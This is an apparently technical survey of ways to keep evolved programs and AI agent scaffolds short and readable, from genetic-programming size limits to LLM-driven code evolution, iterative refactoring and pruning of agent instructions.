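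The way researchers set the penalty reflects this aim. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), which uses a language model to help evolve new features for data tables, controls bloat partly because it reduces interpretability. It tried six penalty coefficients between 0.005 and 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest prediction error on validation data. If two coefficients had given similar errors, this procedure would not have considered which one produced much clearer formulas.

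Some researchers have replaced size with a measure of how a program behaves. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares node count with six other existing measures of complexity and a new one on 58 real data sets. The new measure blends pairs of nearby data points and calculates how far the formula's output for each blend is from the same blend of its outputs for the original points. A formula that bends sharply between the points scores badly. But a long formula can produce a smooth curve, so this measure could favour one that predicts well and is tedious to read.

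Sambo (2022) penalised programs for running time instead of size. He adapted existing size-control methods to use running time and developed another in which programs race each other. The resulting regression models did better on new data than those from ordinary bloat control. In two applications that built features for other models, his methods reduced the number of features, while bloat control did not. Someone checking such a model would have fewer features to consider. Running time is a poor guide to readability in general code, since a two-line loop can run for hours and a long list of simple assignments can finish almost immediately.

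### Length in LLM-driven search

Current systems for LLM-driven evolution often record program length, and some use it to favour shorter programs. FunSearch does this when it draws parents, and *LLM-Meta-SR* selects on length as well as fitness. A more common design uses length to keep programs varied instead of making them shorter. It relies on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into a grid and keeps only the best one in each cell.

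*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for ranking search results, divides its grid by code length and by how much a program differs from the rest of the population. *LoongFlow* (2025) gives cyclomatic complexity and code length as examples of grid dimensions. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) explains that OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, lets users choose the features that define the grid. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve with a grid based on source length and similarity to other programs.

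In a grid of this kind, programs of very different lengths do not compete for the same cell, so long programs cannot crowd out short ones. The grid also protects long programs. Even if a 200-line program scores higher, a 2,000-line program keeps its place unless a better program arrives in its own cell.

The grid can affect program growth because the system picks parents from it. Suppose the grid contains one program each of 100, 300, 500 and 700 lines, and the system picks a cell at random. The average parent then has 400 lines, even if most of the programs generated so far had about 100. If a program of 900 lines opens a new cell, the average rises to 500. The language model's tendency to add or remove code also affects growth. Other systems pick high-scoring cells more often, so the effect of the grid depends on how a system chooses parents.

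Even within a cell, shorter code often has no advantage. *RankEvolve* and the OpenEvolve set-up in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* replace a program only if the new one has a strictly higher score. If a cell covers lengths from 1,000 to 2,000 characters and contains a program of 1,900, a version of 1,100 characters with the same score cannot replace it. Adding the lexicographic tie-break would allow the replacement without lowering any score, but it would also favor the shorter leap-year test over the clearer one.

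## What happens when program size is capped?

A cap stops evolved programs from growing past a chosen size, but they can still grow up to that size, and in genetic programming a cap can even make early growth faster. A penalty counts every extra node against a program, whereas a cap allows extra nodes without penalty until the program reaches the limit. Penalties also affect which programs become parents, while size and depth limits affect which children may join the population. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) notes that these limits apply at the breeding phase.

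### Koza's depth limit

The most widely copied cap, a maximum tree depth of 17, comes from John Koza's first book on genetic programming (GP), published in 1992. If crossover produces a deeper child, the system discards it and puts one of the parents into the next generation instead (Silva and Costa, 2009, *Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming*). Depth limits were still "ubiquitous in GP practice" in 2026, according to *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*.

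Koza did not expect this limit to matter much, because a tree of two-input operations could still have 131,072 functions and terminals. In 2005 Crane and McPhee, in *The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming*, measured how large the trees actually become. They count depth slightly differently, so their limit of 17 allows 262,143 nodes. In their artificial task, a tree scored 1 if its root was labeled 1 and all its other nodes were labeled 0, and it scored 0 otherwise, so large trees had no direct advantage over small ones. Over 3,000 generations of crossover, the average size settled at about 42 nodes, and the largest of nearly 100 million trees had 341.

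The limit has such a strong effect because evolved trees are usually long and thin. A typical tree is already 17 levels deep at about 46 nodes, according to the formula for the depth of random binary trees, √(2π × size).

In one run out of hundreds, the average size settled at about 50,000 nodes, and some trees had more than 3.7 million. Runs with the same depth limit of 23 normally settled at about 70 nodes. The run took eight hours instead of five minutes. By chance, its early population had come to consist of bushy trees, which probably produced more bushy trees, and these could become enormous without breaking the depth limit. Crane and McPhee tentatively recommend limiting the number of nodes instead, which would have prevented this.

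### How a cap changes which sizes survive

Suppose two parents have 19 nodes each and the cap is 30 nodes. Crossover produces one child of 35 nodes and one of 3. Without a cap, both children enter the population, and their average size is 19 nodes, the same as their parents'. With Koza's rule, a copy of a 19-node parent replaces the larger child, so the average size of the two programs added falls to 11 nodes.

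In the crossover bias theory, these tiny programs drive growth. Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits* (2008), therefore suspected that caps might add to the growth they were meant to prevent. They first gave every program the same fitness, to see what crossover does by itself. On the artificial ant task, with limits of 25, 50 and 100 nodes, short programs became more common than they were without a limit. This also wastes computing time, because there are few distinct short programs and the system keeps producing ones it has already tried.

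They then restored selection on the task of determining whether four bits contain an even number of ones. They tried limits from 75 to 150 nodes and averaged the results over 100 runs. For the first 10 to 15 generations, before the populations reached their limits, the most common program size was larger under the tighter limits.

Dignum and Poli's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that a size cap initially almost defeats its own purpose. They measured the most common program size, which can rise while the average does not, since a cap also removes the very large programs that pull the average up. They suggest that nobody had noticed the effect before because researchers rarely report the most common size. The cap also still limits size later in the run, when bloat is usually worst. Their advice to leave the cap off until the average size passes a threshold is nevertheless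 easy to follow, though they did not test it.

Copying parents in place of oversized children also moves the population quickly towards the limit, because large parents produce most of the oversized children and so are copied more often than small ones. Silva and Costa discuss two alternatives. The system could repeat the crossover until it produces a child within the limit, but each attempt is another chance to produce a tiny one. Or it could admit the oversized child with a fitness so bad that it never reproduces, as Crane and McPhee did. Silva and Costa think the second option deals better with crossover bias, though it fills places in the population with programs that will never reproduce.

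### Limits that rise with the best program

A fixed cap has to be high enough for the hardest problem the user expects, which leaves plenty of room for bloat on easier ones. Silva and Costa's dynamic limit starts low, at the maximum depth of the initial random trees, and rises only when a deeper program earns it. For each new program, the system does one of three things:

- If the program is within the limit, the system accepts it.
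- If it is too deep but better than every program so far, the system accepts it and raises the limit to its depth.
- If it is too deep and not the best so far, a parent takes its place.

Suppose the depth limit is 6 and the lowest error so far is 10. A child of depth 9 with an error of 11 is rejected, but a child of depth 8 with an error of 9 is accepted because it beats the lowest error, and the limit rises to 8. In a "heavy" version, the limit also falls when a shallower program becomes the best, though never below its starting value. A "very heavy" version removes that minimum. Programs deeper than the lowered limit may stay, but their children cannot be deeper than the deeper parent.

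Silva and Costa compared these rules with Koza's fixed limit, using populations of 1,000 over 50 generations. They also tried versions that limit the number of nodes. These are the shares of 30 runs that found a perfect solution:

| Limit | Curve fitting | Artificial ant | 11-bit multiplexer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth of 17 | 60% | 17% | 27% |
| Dynamic depth | 43% | 17% | 10% |
| Dynamic depth, very heavy | 23% | 30% | 23% |
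| Dynamic size | 13% | 40% | 3% |

No method solved the fourth task, which asks whether five bits contain an even number of ones. The basic dynamic depth limit produced significantly smaller trees than the fixed limit on all four tasks, and its best fitness was never significantly worse. But runs with the fixed limit found a perfect solution in 31 of the 90 cases in the table, compared with 21 of 90 for the dynamic limit. This difference could be due to chance, but 30 runs per task are too few to show that the dynamic limit performs as well as the fixed one.

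On the multiplexer and the five-bit task, all the limits on node count led to significantly worse fitness than the fixed depth limit. Silva and Costa examined the amount of idle code, the variety of programs, the number of copied parents and the bushiness of the trees, but none of these explained the difference. Their result does not contradict Crane and McPhee, who judged limits by how reliably they control size, on a task that did not need larger programs. Limiting depth may be better for finding a good program, and limiting node count for guaranteeing a maximum length.

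A dynamic limit needs more evaluations than a fixed cap, which can discard oversized programs without running them. Under a dynamic limit, the system has to run each oversized program to find out whether it is the best so far. Smaller trees take less time to run, which helps offset the extra evaluations. Silva and Costa compare sizes and fitness but not running times, so it is unclear which method is faster overall.

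Silva and Costa's limit can rise indefinitely unless the user adds a fixed maximum. Using it produces a series of programs of increasing depth and accuracy, and the researchers suggest that users who need to understand the result could choose an earlier, simpler program.

### Steering the whole distribution of sizes

Operator equalisation controls how many programs of each size the population contains. In the original version, from Dignum and Poli, in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, the user chooses a target, such as equal numbers of programs at every length up to 100 nodes. Each range of lengths has an acceptance probability. The system creates a child, looks up the probability for its length and decides at random whether to keep it. If not, the system makes another. After each generation it updates the probabilities:

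new probability = old probability + 0.1 × (target number − actual number) / target number

If a range should hold 200 programs but holds 250, an acceptance probability of 0.8 falls to 0.775.

Programs cannot bloat if the user sets a target in advance for how their sizes are distributed. Within about 20 generations, populations of 10,000 programs matched a target that spread them evenly across sizes. To see how such targets affect fitness, Dignum and Poli compared several with a plain cap of 100 nodes, averaging over 100 runs. On the task of checking whether ten bits contain an even number of ones, targets that favoured long programs beat the plain cap, and a target that favoured short ones did worst. On the task of fitting a formula with ten variables, every target did worse than the plain cap.

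Random samples of programs suggest why. On the ten-bit task, very short programs never got more than half of the cases right. On the formula task, the shortest programs were the best in the initial sample, although a perfect solution needs at least 19 nodes. The plain cap let the population explore short programs for 10 to 15 generations before moving on to longer ones, which a fixed target prevents.

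This version takes little computation because the system checks a child's length before running it. Crossover might in principle never produce an acceptable child, but Dignum and Poli saw no unusually long runs and note that a limit on retries would solve the problem.

Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, describes a later version that recalculates the target in every generation, so the user no longer has to choose one:

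places for a size = population × average fitness at that size / sum of these averages over all sizes

In a population of 100 with three program sizes whose average fitnesses are 2, 3 and 5, the sizes get 20, 30 and 50 places. A child enters if its size has a free place. If that size is full, the child must be better than every program of that size. If its size is outside the current range, it must be the best program of the run so far. The system therefore runs many programs that it then discards. Silva writes that the method is "recognized to be inefficient" and compares methods by generation, although a generation takes far more computing with some methods than with others. She does not report how much computing the method takes.

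One study compared ways of limiting program size on the task of predicting how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream from 241 features of the molecule. Average program size levelled off with operator equalisation, but didn't come close to levelling off with brood recombination, dynamic limits, or the two combined. In the example runs plotted, programs reached roughly 400 nodes under standard genetic programming and 150 under equalisation. Errors on new drugs did not differ significantly between the methods.

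The method's designers meant the target to give more places to the sizes with the best programs, but Silva then found that a few terrible programs made it almost flat. Suppose the average errors at four sizes are 30, 35, 40 and 10,000, and the system converts each error to a fitness by subtracting it from 10,001. The first three sizes then have fitnesses of 9,971, 9,966 and 9,961, and each gets 100 places in a population of 300.

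When Silva deliberately made the target flat, the programs fitted the training data significantly better than those from any other method, at about the same average size as before. Some of the improvement may come from more searching, because the flat version also rejects more programs. Silva attributes the small programs to the flat target keeping part of the population short even after longer programs outperform shorter ones. A cap does not do this, because the whole population can gather just below it.

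### Caps on agent code

Several common design choices limit how much of an agent's code can change or grow. For example, FunSearch can change only one function, and Lin and colleagues' system can change only the scaffold's own files. A language model's context window, the most text it can process at once, also limits how many instructions, tool descriptions and memories a scaffold can load together, but it doesn't limit the tools' code, which runs outside the model.

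*RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves a team of agents to brainstorm experiments for recommendation systems at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Each proposed edit may change at most 120 lines and add at most 6,000 characters. Without the character limit, an edit could stay within 120 lines by making them very long.

These limits apply to each edit, not to the finished agents. The system accepts at most one edit per round, so over 30 rounds the agents could still grow by 180,000 characters. The limits keep every change short, which helps a reviewer who reads changes as they arrive much more than one who sees only the final version.

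The system also restricts where edits can go. At the first level, an edit may change one designated agent. At the second it may change any existing agent, and at the third it may also add or remove agents and change how they pass on work. Zhao and colleagues compared fixed levels with a schedule that cycles through all three, scoring the results from 0 to 5:

| Editable region | Final test score |
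|---|---|
| Level 1 throughout | 3.85 |
| Level 2 throughout | 4.07 |
| Level 3 throughout | 4.06 |
| Cycle of 1, 2 and 3 | 4.34 |

The smallest region gave the worst result, but permanent access to everything was no better than the middle level. Every condition had the same limits on lines and characters, so the experiment did not test how those limits affected the agents' quality or length.

In another experiment, the system chose which agents to change before the model wrote the edit, and rejected any edit that changed a different set. Adding this check raised the score from 3.94 to 4.04 and slightly reduced token use per round. It also lets a reviewer know in advance which files an edit can affect. An edit can remove an agent, but a new version replaces the current one only if it scores more than 0.05 points higher. As in the scaffold searches discussed earlier, a deletion that leaves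 the score unchanged is not rewarded.

### Growth outside the counted region

A cap on one part of an agent might push code into parts it does not cover. This is conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues report no such movement and the earlier scaffold studies did not test for it. If the main program has a limit of 400 lines, an agent can easily move a 300-line routine into a helper file and import it with a single line. It can also replace a dozen conditions in the code with a paragraph in a prompt, which does not add to the count of Python lines. Or it can call an outside library, which shortens the program but means the reviewer must trust or read code that somebody else maintains.

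In genetic programming, Crane and McPhee found that depth limits made trees slightly bushier, and in one run the trees grew to millions of nodes without exceeding the limit. A cap on the number of nodes prevents this. An equivalent cap for a scaffold would have to count all the text that the agent can load or run, including prompts, tool descriptions, memories and helper files, along with a list of the libraries it uses.

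A cap helps an auditor by limiting how much there is to read, but only if the limit is close to what a person can manage. A limit of 100 nodes is useful, but a depth limit of 17 still allows trees of up to 262,143 nodes, even if most are far smaller.

Capping program size doesn't ensure that the code is clear. Like a penalty on size, a cap can favor the more obscure leap-year test because it is shorter than the familiar one. If the cap counts characters, a program near the limit may lose its comments and descriptive names first. Leaving comments out of the count and treating every name as one token would remove the incentive to drop comments and shorten names, but dense logic would still count as short.

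## Can language models keep evolved code short and readable?

Language models can keep evolved code much shorter without lowering its score, at least when the system also selects for short programs. It is less certain whether they keep it readable, because the experiments mostly measure the code and not how well people understand it.

Language models can probably help keep evolved code readable, because they learn from code that people wrote for other people and so tend to use descriptive names, comments and familiar structures. A prompt can explicitly request these features, whereas a penalty on program size only favours shorter code. A prompt can also tell the model to simplify, and the model can then rewrite a whole passage, for instance by replacing the obscure leap-year test with the familiar calendar rule. The mutation chains of Gurkan and colleagues showed that models strongly favour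 familiar structures even without such a request. But a familiar structure can still be longer than necessary, and models often leave old code in place when they should delete it.

### A length limit backed by selection

*LLM-Meta-SR* provides the most direct test. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-5 Mini, to improve the Python function that chooses parents in a GP system. In each of 20 generations, the model writes 20 new functions, 19 by combining two earlier functions and one by changing the best function so far. The system scores each function by running GP with it on four data sets and measuring how well the resulting formulas predict data held back from training, with 1 as a perfect score.

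The system controls length in two ways. The prompt asks for no more than 30 lines and, when the model combines two parents, tells it how long each of them is. A survival rule then compares old and new functions on score and length. As in Pareto selection, some functions dominate others, and a dominated function loses points according to how closely its code resembles each function that dominates it. Here is an invented example:

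| Function | Score | Lines | Similarity to functions that dominate it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 40 | none dominate it | 0 |
| B | 0.82 | 60 | 0.9 to A | −0.9 |
| C | 0.80 | 70 | 0.3 to A, 0.4 to B | −0.7 |

If only two can survive, the rule keeps A and C. It drops B, even though B is shorter than C and scores better, because B is nearly a copy of A. The rule therefore removes long near-copies first and is more likely to keep long code that does something different.

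The researchers ran the system with and without this length control. In all the runs below, they switched off the system's method for pairing parents with complementary strengths, so the two halves of each row differ only in length control. The figures are medians of three runs, with one exception.

| Model | Expert advice in prompt | Length with control | Length without control | Score with control | Score without control |
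|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 lines | 80 lines | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 lines | 222 lines (one run) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 lines | 124 lines | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 lines | 211 lines | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Length control made the best functions 46 to 83 per cent shorter, and the scores never differed by more than 0.01. The extra lines brought no measurable benefit, so this is clearer evidence of bloat than the growth in the earlier studies of LLM-driven evolution, which usually came with better scores. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only three runs and the lengths varied widely without control. The 222-line figure comes from a single run because the other two did not finish within 24 hours. In a further comparison, where mutation produced five of every 20 functions, the best functions had 48 lines with length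 control and 101 without, again with equal scores.

With length control, the prompt asked the model for functions of at most 30 lines, but median lengths in the main experiments ranged from 36 to 55 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. The system did not reject functions that exceeded the limit.

It is unclear how much the length limit in the prompt helped keep the code short. *LLM-Meta-SR* counts both this limit and the survival rule as bloat control, but its description of the runs without bloat control mentions only a different survival rule. If the prompt still included the limit in those runs, functions of more than 200 lines evolved despite it, and the survival rule was mostly responsible for the shorter code. If the researchers removed both, either could be responsible.

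The expert advice mostly describes what a good selection function should do, but it also includes an instruction to "favor clear, concise logic". Removing the advice therefore removed a request for simple code, which may be one reason the longest functions came from runs with neither the advice nor length control. The advice also came with an outline of the function for the model to fill in, which may also have kept the code short.

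The choice of measure avoids some of the perverse incentives that size limits can create. The researchers counted lines instead of tokens so that descriptive names would cost nothing, and comments are free too. Putting several steps on one line still pays. The highest-scoring function, which they call Omni, picks a formula with this expression:

```
population[np.lexsort((complexity, subset_mse[:, i]))[0]]
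```

Omni sorts the formulas by error and uses complexity only to break ties. Complexity comes first in the brackets, so a reader has to know that this sorting function treats the last item as the most important. The printed version of Omni has no comment explaining this, although a comment would not have counted towards its length.

### A fault in a short function

Omni also contains a bug. It divides the training data into 50 subsets and, for each one, selects the formula with the lowest error as a parent. Twenty-five of the subsets are consecutive blocks of rows. If there are 60 rows and each block has seven, the first nine blocks use up all the data and the other 16 are empty. Omni gives every formula an infinite error on an empty block, so all the formulas tie and Omni selects the smallest one, however badly it predicts. In this example, it would choose 16 of the 50 parents this way.

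Evolution could not have removed this bug. The smallest data set used for scoring had 240 rows, and 80 per cent of them, or 192, went into training. That was enough to put data in all 25 blocks, so a function with the bug scored exactly the same as one without it.

The researchers found the bug by reading the code closely. They fixed it by adding one line and slightly changing another, and the new version did better on small data sets. This is only one case, but it suggests a practical benefit of short code, since the same mistake would probably have been harder to spot among 222 lines. The bug was not obvious even in a short function, because the code that assigns the infinite error looks like a sensible precaution against empty blocks.

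### Asking repeatedly for readable code

Another approach is to let the program evolve and then have a language model tidy it up. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested what happens when a model tidies the same code repeatedly. They gave 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines to GPT-5.1 with the instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability", then fed each result back with the same instruction for five rounds. The model had no memory of earlier rounds. The files came from a public collection of textbook algorithms and were already tidy.

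Most of the changes came early. The model left 45 per cent of lines unchanged in the first round, 76 per cent in the second and 92 per cent in the fifth. The files also grew:

| Average per file | At the start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 58 | 73 |
| Methods | 3.1 | about 6 |
| Inline comments | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The model mainly split the code into smaller methods, which accounts for much of the growth. Asking for readable code can therefore make it longer, so a system that tidies each program and then favors shorter programs might discard the tidied version.

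The model also deleted almost all the inline comments. Some may have been useless, but Peitek and colleagues point out that comments can record design decisions and past bug fixes that are not apparent from the code. Such comments are particularly important in evolved programs. For example, a comment could record that an earlier version failed with a different constant. If a tidying step removed that comment, the reader would be left with an unexplained number.

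Peitek and colleagues repeated the experiment with two altered copies of every file, one with meaningless names and comments and the other with no comments. After five rounds, all three versions had about the same number of lines of code and methods. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has an internal standard for an optimally readable program. The model did bring different files closer to a common style, but the evidence for a single standard is weaker than that suggests. The original files and the copies without comments began with the same code, yet their similarity score fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 as the model rewrote them.

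The wording of the prompt affected whether the model kept making many changes in later rounds. When the prompt put special emphasis on naming, the model renamed something on about a fifth of the lines per round, even in later rounds, and sometimes switched back and forth between similar names. A reviewer who read every change would have to check all these renamings, though most should not affect what the program does. When the prompt emphasised comments, the model made many changes in the first round and few after that.

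Tidying occasionally broke the code. Peitek and colleagues ran the existing tests for 154 of the files and found that the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round. The failures typically involved special cases such as empty input, much like the bug in Omni. Most of the changes happen in the first two rounds, so there is little reason to take this risk in every generation. It would be safer to tidy the program once or twice at the end and rerun the tests.

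The code thus settles into a stable form, but the experiment does not show that this form is easier to read. Peitek and colleagues thought the samples they checked had clearly improved, but they acknowledge that they did not measure readability systematically.

### Deleting an agent's instructions

Most of the scaffold searches described earlier give no credit for removing an instruction that does nothing. Cortex, a tool for the coding agent Claude Code, accepts such deletions. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) applies the tool to rules and skills, two kinds of text that developers write for the agent. A rule loads automatically when the agent reads a matching file. A skill is a guide, and the agent sees only a short description of it until it opens the guide.

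Cortex adds a rule or skill only if the agent does better with it on tasks saved from the developer's past sessions. To decide whether to delete one, it runs the agent on each relevant task three times with the text and three times without. It keeps the text if any of the following is true:

- Without the text, the agent passes at least two fewer runs in total.
- Without the text, the agent passes at least two fewer runs on any single task.
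- The agent passed a task all three times with the text but failed it at least once without.
- The agent never used the text during the test.

Otherwise Cortex deletes it. The last condition protects instructions for rare situations, which look useless until the situation arises.

The third condition also protects a lot of useless text. Suppose a useless rule loads on ten tasks, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of passing each run with or without it. For a single task, the probability of three passes with the rule and at least one failure without it is

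0.9³ × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.20

The probability that this happens on at least one of the ten tasks is 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.89, so Cortex would keep the useless rule roughly nine times out of ten. This caution may be reasonable if losing a helpful rule does more harm than keeping a useless one, but chance alone can then preserve much of the padding.

Giampieri saw this kind of error in practice. Cortex judged six of eight items correctly, but only two of the four he had planted to test it. It kept one useless skill, which the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it.

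Cortex did better at adding instructions. Giampieri had it learn a small project's coding conventions from a simulated developer's corrections, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. On new tasks involving these conventions, the agent's success rate rose by 55 percentage points compared with having no rules or skills. A stronger model benefited much less. The instructions from one run raised Haiku's success rate by 66.7 points but Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, and a deletion test after the switch to Sonnet marked two of the four items as removable. Cortex retests every item after a change of model, which is a sensible time to look for instructions the agent no longer needs.

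Zhao and colleagues leave less of the decision to the language model. In RobustSGPO, their system for evolving a team of agents, a controller chooses at random what kind of edit to make, and the options include removing an agent. If it chooses removal, a fixed program deletes the agent's file, so the model cannot respond by adding more instructions. With the fixed program, 28 of 36 attempts to add or remove agents were valid, compared with 22 of 45 when the model wrote the edits itself. However, the program does not update the other agents' instructions, so they could still mention a deleted agent unless a later check catches it.

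The complete system finished 24 of 30 new tasks, compared with 18 for the method it was based on. The two differed in several ways, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of removals or the length of the final agents. Their results show that a system can delete reliably, but not that it leaves people with less to read.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolves agents that solve cybersecurity challenges. The system edits the agent's scaffold in four parts, and for each part it shows the model the agent's current implementation and the previous round's changes. The current text serves as a guide to length. The model may leave a part unchanged, and the system reverts edits that fail a basic check. The main experiments measure how many challenges the agents solve, so they do not show whether the existing text keeps new versions short.

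The way Fan and colleagues organise the search may limit growth more effectively. Each search starts from the same minimal agent, works on a single challenge, and by default ends after at most three generations, so additions cannot accumulate from one challenge to the next. This works when nobody needs to keep the evolved agent, but a team that wants one agent to improve over months cannot restart it for each challenge.

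### Names and comments that misdescribe the code

Descriptive names and comments help only if they are accurate. GP trees may be hard to read, but they rarely contain labels that misdescribe a calculation. Peitek and colleagues cite earlier work which concluded that poor comments are worse than no comments because they mislead maintainers.

*LLM-Meta-SR* happens to contain an example. One of the evolved functions that it prints in full includes this line:

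```
mse_full = np.mean((cases[i] - preds[i]) ** 2)
```

MSE stands for mean squared error, the average squared difference between the correct values and the predictions. The line would be right if `cases` held the correct values. But an earlier line fills `cases` with the squared errors themselves, so the function subtracts the prediction from the squared error and squares the result. For a single data point, this can turn a perfect prediction into the worse one:

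| Correct value | Prediction | Squared error | What the function calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | (0 − 10)² = 100 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | (9 − 7)² = 4 |

The function favours formulas with low `mse_full`, so in this example it would favour the wrong prediction. A comment above the calculation also refers to MSE, so a reader who checked the variable name against the comment would find that they agree.

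The function became a parent despite the mistake. The system's preliminary checks look for crashes and slow code, and the function did well on one of the four data sets. *LLM-Meta-SR* also calls the quantity a mean squared error when it compares the function with its offspring, so the name may have misled the researchers too. The offspring inherited this part of its method from the other parent, which handles the errors correctly.

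A single function cannot show how common such mistakes are, but evolved agents have produced similar ones, such as the comment "Insert at the correct position" above code that no longer matched the tool's description. Selection does little to prevent them, because changing a name or comment normally has no effect on the score. A false statement in an agent's prompt or tool description can affect the score, however, because the agent acts on it.

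### Checking the code without trusting its labels

Reviewers can check a program without relying on its names by using tests, ablation and independent review. The tests have to cover parts of the program as well as its overall score, which revealed neither of the faults above. For `mse_full`, a tester could supply perfect predictions and check that the result is zero. For Omni, they could supply 60 rows and check that every subset contains data. Descriptive names are useful here even when they are wrong, because a name like `mse_full`, unlike `x3`, describes a specific calculation that a tester can check for.

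Ablation means removing a part and measuring what changes, as Cortex does with rules and skills. It can show that a part makes no difference, even if the part was described confidently, but it does not show what a part does. Like pruning by test, it would also have made Omni's code for empty blocks look unnecessary, because no block was empty during scoring.

An independent reviewer could work from a copy of the program with its names and comments removed. In an experiment, Peitek and colleagues replaced all the names in the files with meaningless ones, and GPT-5.1 worked out new names from the code. In their spot checks, the new names fitted what the variables did. A second model could rename the parts of an evolved program in the same way, and a person could then check any quantity whose new name disagreed with the original.

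Evolved code would be a harder test than those files, which contained common algorithms that the model had probably seen in training. Peitek and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models relied heavily on names and did poorly when the names were obscured. A model reviewing a program may therefore accept false labels if it sees them, and may fail to work out the correct ones if they are hidden. Researchers could measure both problems by putting false names into programs whose behaviour they know and counting how many the reviewers catch.
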